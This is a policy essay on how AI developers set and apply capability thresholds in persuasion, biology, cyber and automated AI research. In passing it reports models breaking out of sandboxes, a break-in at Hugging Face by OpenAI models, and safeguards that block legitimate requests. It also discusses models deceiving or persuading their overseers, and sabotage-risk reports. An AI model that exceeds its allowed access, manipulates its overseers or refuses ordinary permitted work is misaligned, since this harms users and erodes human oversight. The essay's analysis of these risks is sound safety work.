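If a company wrongly designates a model as capable of automated AI research, few outside users are directly affected, because they can still use the public version. The restrictions fall mainly on the company's own researchers. The harm comes from slower development, which also delays whatever benefits the next model would bring.

Restricting automated research slows safety research too. Mint reports that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. If AI-driven work accounts for 30% of the total, stopping it would remove 60% of the computing power for safety research and only 28% of the power for everything else. Business Today notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, so the loss might be smaller. Even so, a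 company that restricts automated research should try to exempt safety work.

Pausing research altogether sets a company back the most, and rivals can undo much of the benefit. If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going, a six-month pause delays the danger by at most three months, but the company loses six months of research. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and it wants a way to verify that developers in several countries have slowed down together. This argument also serves Anthropic's own interest in not pausing alone.

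The table compares hypothetical safeguards for a model that would cause $10 billion of harm at r = 0.6 or $40 billion at r = 0.9. Costs and harms are per company.

| Safeguard | Cost ($ billion) | Share of harm averted | Bar at r = 0.6 | Bar at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing by people | 0.1 | 20% | 5% | About 1% |
| Pause by one company | 5 | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Pause that rivals match | 5 | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |

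Even at the lower value of r, a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify keeping people in charge of testing. At that value, though, a company would need to be nearly certain of danger to justify pausing on its own. A single designation that triggers every safeguard would therefore come too late for measures such as human-led testing or too early for measures such as a pause. A company could instead bring in independent testers while the evidence of danger is still weak, and meanwhile find out whether r is high enough to justify a pause.

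## Persuasion: whether it should be designated at all

In biology, a missed capability could clearly lead to a catastrophe, but testers struggle to measure whether a model has it. Persuasion is easier to measure, because testers can ask people what they think before and after they talk to a model and get results within weeks. But it is harder to show that changed opinions led to a disaster, or that a model changed them. Nearly everyone who writes also has a lawful reason to persuade somebody.

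### How OpenAI tracked persuasion and then dropped it

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) listed persuasion as a danger alongside cyber, CBRN and autonomy, and set four levels of risk for it. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI worried that models could supply it at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match or do |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
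| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. Testers can check for the Medium level by comparing a model with ordinary people. It is hard to see what test would establish the High level, because people who change a whole country rely on fame, organisation and timing as well as argument.

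In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets all five criteria below. It wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones they fail.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Whether persuasion meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, though the path is long |
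| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: tests track opinions |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful: nobody knows how to price a distorted election |
| Net new | Harm that nobody could cause in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021 | Probably: skilled persuaders existed, but not at this price |
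| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or cannot feasibly remedy | Disputed |

OpenAI still studies some of the old persuasion category in other research. Its work on long-range autonomy includes whether models can trick people into helping with an attack, and it also studies whether models can deceive the people overseeing them.

### The case for monitoring after release

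OpenAI said it would handle other persuasion risks through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions restrictions on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing before release does, and gives influence operations as an example.

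This makes sense for influence operations, which may use hundreds of accounts to post messages that look harmless individually. A developer can spot the pattern once the accounts are active, but no test of a single conversation would reveal it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought the change reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than the risk of chemical or biological attack.

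Monitoring also detects an operation only after it has started, and it covers only models that run on the developer's own servers. OpenAI benefits commercially from a rule that never delays a release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

### Experiments on political opinions

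For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

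Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to each participant added less than half a point, so the common fear of individually targeted propaganda may be exaggerated.

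Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart and probably equally large, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers would expect from using 100 times as much computing power. A developer that tests only new, larger models could therefore miss a jump in persuasiveness caused by an update to an old one.

The researchers also made a small open-weight model more persuasive by adding a second model that chose the best of at least 12 possible replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could do something similar without a leading model, so safeguards on leading models can prevent less harm.

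The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a different model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making more claims.

### Competition with expert persuaders

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how much their opinions changed relative to a neutral chat.

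| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

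AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write messages as short as theirs and wait as long before sending them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that a developer could limit the length and speed of a model's replies in political conversations instead of making it refuse to have them. Such a limit would not remove AI's other advantage, which is that one model can talk to a million people at once.

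In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The June version of the paper described the AI as nearly three times as effective, but the ratio is slightly above three in the revised figures. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is much better established.

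These models are clearly past Medium by OpenAI's 2023 definitions. The experiments do not establish that any of them is High, because persuading one stranger at a time is different from bringing about change across a country.

### From a paid conversation to an election

None of these experiments measured votes. The researchers paid people to take part, and the political conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Voters at home, who aren't paid, can leave a conversation at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is.

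Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into such a conversation, and every point of opinion change makes one in 100 of them switch sides. The second assumption is probably generous, because votes are harder to shift than views on a single policy. An effect of 13 points would make 0.26% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by about half a percentage point. That could decide a very close election, but not most others.

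The effects also faded over time. In September 2026, the researchers contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The invented campaign would move the margin by less than 0.1 percentage points if its effect were 1.9 points.

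The danger to elections depends heavily on how many people a campaign can reach in the last days before a vote and on whether its opponents use the same tools, and testing a model before release doesn't measure either of these.

### Whether people would want to undo the harm

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that gradual harm can still be irreversible. He accepts that a company can leave out of its framework harms that society can notice and repair after they start, but says that people who have been persuaded may not want to repair anything, and may persuade others not to. He also says a model at the old Critical level could convince its testers that it was harmless, and he thinks the problem starts well below that level.

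The follow-up survey is evidence against the first part of this argument, at least for a single conversation with a current model. Most participants drifted back towards their old views without anyone correcting them. However, an election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and a government that won through manipulation could make the next election less fair.

Repeated conversations could also have much larger effects, and many people already talk to the same AI system every day. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at about 17 points (10/0.6), and with one a week, at almost 50. The weekly figure is probably far too high, since people get used to the same arguments,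 but no experiment so far rules out a large cumulative effect.

thezvi's argument is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion, because the tests are cheap and testers should run them while they can still trust their own judgement. At the roughly £12 an hour that the researchers paid, 1,000 half-hour sessions cost about £6,000 in participants' pay, compared with millions of dollars for a laboratory trial in biology. It is a weaker reason to impose safeguards now, since nobody has shown that any model has the kind of influence he describes.

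### Google DeepMind's threshold and the European Code

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in specific high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The definition gives no figure for "substantially", so outsiders cannot tell whether a shift of 13 points would count.

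Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. In a study published in March, it randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or non-AI material. It measured how well the models manipulated people and how readily they tried. The second measure matters because a model that manipulates without instructions could affect ordinary users, not just the targets of a propagandist. Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, kept the threshold (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

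The EU Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but the framework OpenAI wrote to meet the Code sets no tiers for that risk. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber and loss of control, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. A company can reasonably decide that a risk does not justify safeguards before release, but only if it has some estimate of the harm.

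### Correcting false beliefs

AI's persuasive skill can also protect people from manipulation. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A health agency might use similar conversations to answer false claims about vaccines, although Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test the effect on compliance with public-health policy.

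This defensive value is less secure than in cyber, where a patched flaw stays patched, because someone who has given up a false belief can be talked into it again. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Whether persuasive AI leaves people better informed therefore depends mainly on who uses it and how accurate the model is.

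Labelling AI content may not help much either. OpenAI supports technical standards and state laws for disclosing where AI content came from, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

### What a false alarm would restrict

Students writing essays, charities asking for money and job applicants all try to persuade people. A filter cannot easily separate this work from manipulation, because the same paragraph can be an honest argument from one person and propaganda from another. Suppose 200 million people ask a model for help with persuasive writing once every working day, safeguards wrongly block 5% of the requests, and each refusal wastes five minutes of time worth $30 an hour. The lost time alone would cost about $6 billion a year. That matches the made-up figure for the cost of persuasion safeguards, which was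 higher than the harm they averted.

Counting only lost time also leaves out the harm to free speech. In 2023, OpenAI listed both scams and get-out-the-vote campaigns among the activities that a model rated Medium would help, though encouraging people to vote is lawful and usually welcome. A ban on political uses would apply to both a foreign propagandist and a tenants' group writing to its council. The tenants' group may lose most, because the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model and a rich campaign can hire writers. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals.

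Verified access would be a poor remedy. A company can reasonably ask a security professional for an employer's letter before providing an attack tool, but it should not make people explain their political purpose before helping them with an argument. Some lawful speakers also need to stay anonymous.

Restrictions also give developers more power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company's own monitoring would not protect the public from this, so outsiders should be able to check whether its models treat opposing positions alike.

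### Evidence that would justify designation before release

On current evidence, developers should test persuasion before release and publish the results, but should not designate a model just because it wins arguments with people who are paid to talk to it. The case for designation would be much stronger if people who were free to leave kept talking to the model, and if it changed high-stakes decisions such as votes or large payments. Researchers would also need to show that the effect lasts or grows with repeated use, and that pre-release test results predict it.

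A field experiment could provide some of this evidence. Researchers could randomly offer volunteers a nonpartisan conversation that encourages them to vote, then check official turnout records where the law allows. They would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in turnout from 50% to 51%. That is expensive but possible, since the 2025 experiments had almost 77,000 participants in total.

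Even strong evidence of danger would not justify costly safeguards before release if they prevented little more harm than monitoring. Suppose a dangerous persuasive model would cause $10 billion of harm, monitoring would prevent $6 billion of it, and adding broad filters would prevent another $1 billion. If the filters cost $6 billion, they would not be worthwhile even if the model were certain to be dangerous. A limit on accounts that hold thousands of political conversations a day might prevent the same $1 billion for $0.2 billion. That limit would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above 20%.

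A much lower bar for evidence makes sense when a model might persuade the people who oversee it. Developers can test for this ability before release by having the model try to talk staff into approving an unsafe request. The safeguards could be as simple as requiring a second person, who has not talked to the model, to approve important decisions. Such safeguards would hardly affect ordinary users and would not restrict political speech, so a company should adopt them even if the evidence of danger is weak.

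## What developers did when they could not rule a capability out

Most of the bars worked out so far rest on invented costs, but developers' real decisions offer another kind of evidence. If developers require less proof in biology than in cyber, they should have designated models in biology on weaker evidence than in cyber. The table lists the main decisions since May 2025.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the developer said | What followed |
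|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's for CBRN | Not yet determined | Stricter filters and security |
| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | OpenAI's High in biology | No "definitive evidence" | Filters and monitoring |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High in cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution | Cyber safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's for automated research | Not passed, but hard to rule out | A published report on sabotage risk |
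| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's High in cyber | Designated | Added safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None in cyber | No finding required | Access for about 50 organisations |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical in cyber | "Cannot rule out" | Pause of some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical in cyber | Believed to meet it | Limited access, more monitoring |
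| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's two for chemical and biological weapons | Over the lower, not the higher | Biology safeguards |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's Critical in cyber | Designated | Vetted customers only |

### Biology

In May 2025, Anthropic required stricter safeguards for any model it had not shown to be far enough below its capability thresholds. It had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had not reached a conclusion about Claude Opus 4. It therefore applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

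A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one treated as if it had. It made no difference to users, who met the same filters either way. The provisional wording mainly made it easier for Anthropic to change its mind.

The filters targeted extended help with a weapon, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The security measures were much broader and included more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief copying the model's very large weights would take longer and be easier to catch. A stolen model could be misused in any domain, so security measures adopted because of uncertain evidence about CBRN weapons also reduced the risk of cyberattacks.

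Two months later, OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 as it had in the system card.

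More than a year later, OpenAI still described its biology designation of GPT-6 Astra as precautionary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a benchmark based on expert performance.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
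| Errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts Astra as passing three of the four tests. Astra passes the test of hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI treats every refusal as a correct answer, since the model might have been able to answer the question. The score is therefore an upper bound on the model's knowledge, and it already includes some precaution before anyone decides how much proof to require. OpenAI also thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory trials could still change its conclusion.

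OpenAI did not raise Astra's designation to Critical, the level for models that help experts create dangerous new threats. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all four tests of biological prediction. For example, it scored 0.45 on predicting which animals' cells some newly found bat coronaviruses could enter, where the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls those thresholds preliminary. SecureBio also tested Astra, which gave the first answer to receive full marks on SecureBio's test of evading DNA order screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical.

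Anthropic has made similar split findings. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons. In November it found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes some of the evidence. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work that teams did with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

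thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether 5 out of 10 for feasibility would have changed the decision.

### Cyber before Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, just as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology.

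In April, OpenAI designated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's policy had once listed cyber operations as a possible danger whose threshold was "not clear at present". The February 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped the category without settling what the threshold should be, though Anthropic continued to test for cyber capabilities.

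Yet Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It limited access more tightly than the other company did, though it would look less cautious to someone who counted only formal designations. The missing threshold still matters because Anthropic could have released the model more widely without breaking its own rules.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks high-risk cyber work and most biology research. It blocks about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic can therefore loosen or tighten safeguards considerably in either domain without a change in designation.

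### Astra's 25 days

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of strong test results, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights and monitored its actions during training and testing. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. This was less than the general halt in development that OpenAI's framework describes for Critical models, but the company had not yet concluded that Astra was one.

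On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score was weaker evidence than it seemed, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

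The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave Astra no hints. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

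This comes close to directly showing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, which is what the threshold describes. Some doubt remains because the threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI doesn't say how many is enough. Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI therefore had to use some judgement about what the threshold means, even for this firmer designation.

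OpenAI released Astra two days later with most of its advanced cyber abilities blocked for ordinary users. The standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to security.

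### The same words in both domains

OpenAI used nearly the same language for biology and cyber. In 2025 it designated models in biology without definitive evidence, and in August 2026 it acted on Astra because it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI said it was applying to Astra the same principle it had followed in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology.

However, the thresholds are very different. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice, but it reaches Critical in cyber only if it can attack many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI may restrict models sooner in biology because the threshold there is a lower level of ability, even if the company requires the same certainty in both domains.

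The uncertainty also lasted much longer in biology. In cyber, OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the capability to believing it was present. In biology, it was still calling its designation precautionary almost 14 months after the release of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI can watch a model attack a browser, but it has no equally direct test in biology. A precautionary designation can therefore become permanent in biology, while in cyber it may last only a short time until better tests are available.

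None of this shows that the bar is the same across domains, because "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. Suppose OpenAI uses a bar of 1% in biology and 40% in cyber. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous in each domain, it will designate the model in both, as would a company with a uniform 20% bar. The two companies would decide differently only if a probability fell between their bars. At 10% in each domain, for example, OpenAI would designate the model only in biology, and the other company would designate it in neither. OpenAI has published no such probabilities, so an outsider cannot identify these cases.

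### Automated research

Anthropic treated uncertainty about automated AI research differently from uncertainty about biology. It had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it had not finished assessing the model's biology capabilities. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, while admitting that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence.

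Anthropic declined to designate Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold, but took much of the precaution that crossing it would have required. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an argument identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

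thezvi thinks this position is no longer tenable. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed came out a few days before the assessment of Mythos 5.2, and the threshold is a doubling. If Anthropic treated research as it treated CBRN weapons in 2025, an estimate so close to the threshold would be enough. In Anthropic's defence, METR's figure refers to a newer internal model, and a doubling counts only if AI causes it. But these are reasons to doubt that the threshold has been crossed, and a precautionary rule asks whether the company can be confident that it has not.

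OpenAI also found Astra below High in self-improvement and did not add a precautionary designation. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the company's threshold. So both developers have designated models on uncertain evidence in biology, but neither has yet done so in automated research.

Anthropic has also changed the definitions of the two thresholds that it says its models have not crossed. In April 2026 it clarified that the first requires progress in AI capabilities as a whole to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. In May it revised the second, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Its August risk report lists updates to both. The changes may well be improvements, but they make it harder to compare a negative finding in November with one in February.

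### Other explanations for the pattern

The low cost of safeguards could explain some of the early decisions in biology. Anthropic had begun preparing its stricter protections before it had a model that seemed to need them, and its tests suggested that the new filters would add only moderate computing costs. Once a company has built a narrow filter, switching it on costs little, so even a small chance of danger justifies using it, even if the company is no more cautious about biology than about other risks.

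But cost cannot explain OpenAI's response in the Astra case. The company delayed parts of its most important product, accepted that the safeguards would frustrate paying customers, and added monitoring that uses a lot of computing power. Commercial pressure may still have shaped the response, since the delay lasted only weeks and OpenAI found its new safeguards sufficient just before launch. A Critical rating also advertises a model's capability, so it isn't purely a commercial loss.

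Both companies have a reason to avoid a designation in automated research, since it would mostly restrict their own work. The evidence for capability in automated research is also more indirect than a working attack on a browser. Either would be enough to explain the companies' decisions so far.

The effect of public pressure is hard to separate from that of the August test results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards to both preliminary evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in. Without it, the company might have responded less strongly to the same test results. The break-in does not explain the biology designations made a year earlier, in 2025.

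### Decisions since October

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, which fits the pattern in cyber. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, according to CNA. On ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The two Critical models, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, scored higher than the High one, but OpenAI has not said that any score between 32% and 42% marks the boundary between the ratings.

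Anthropic has also taken a precaution that did not depend on a threshold. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its methods for aligning the model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the delay. A company can evidently take such precautions without a designation, but outsiders cannot predict when it will do so.

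These decisions are also weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. After OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, it would have been strange not to designate GPT-5 a month later, and the same is true of GPT-6 Cyber after Astra. Nearly all the designations come from one company, which chose the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results. Outsiders cannot fully check what the company does after a designation, either. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's 2025 assessment, calls a claim to have met the company's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

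The most useful cases for comparing the bars would be models that developers considered designating but did not, and companies say much less about these than about the models they designated. If OpenAI published the range of probabilities its Safety Advisory Group considered for each one, readers could see whether a 10% chance of danger had been enough for designation in biology but not in cyber.
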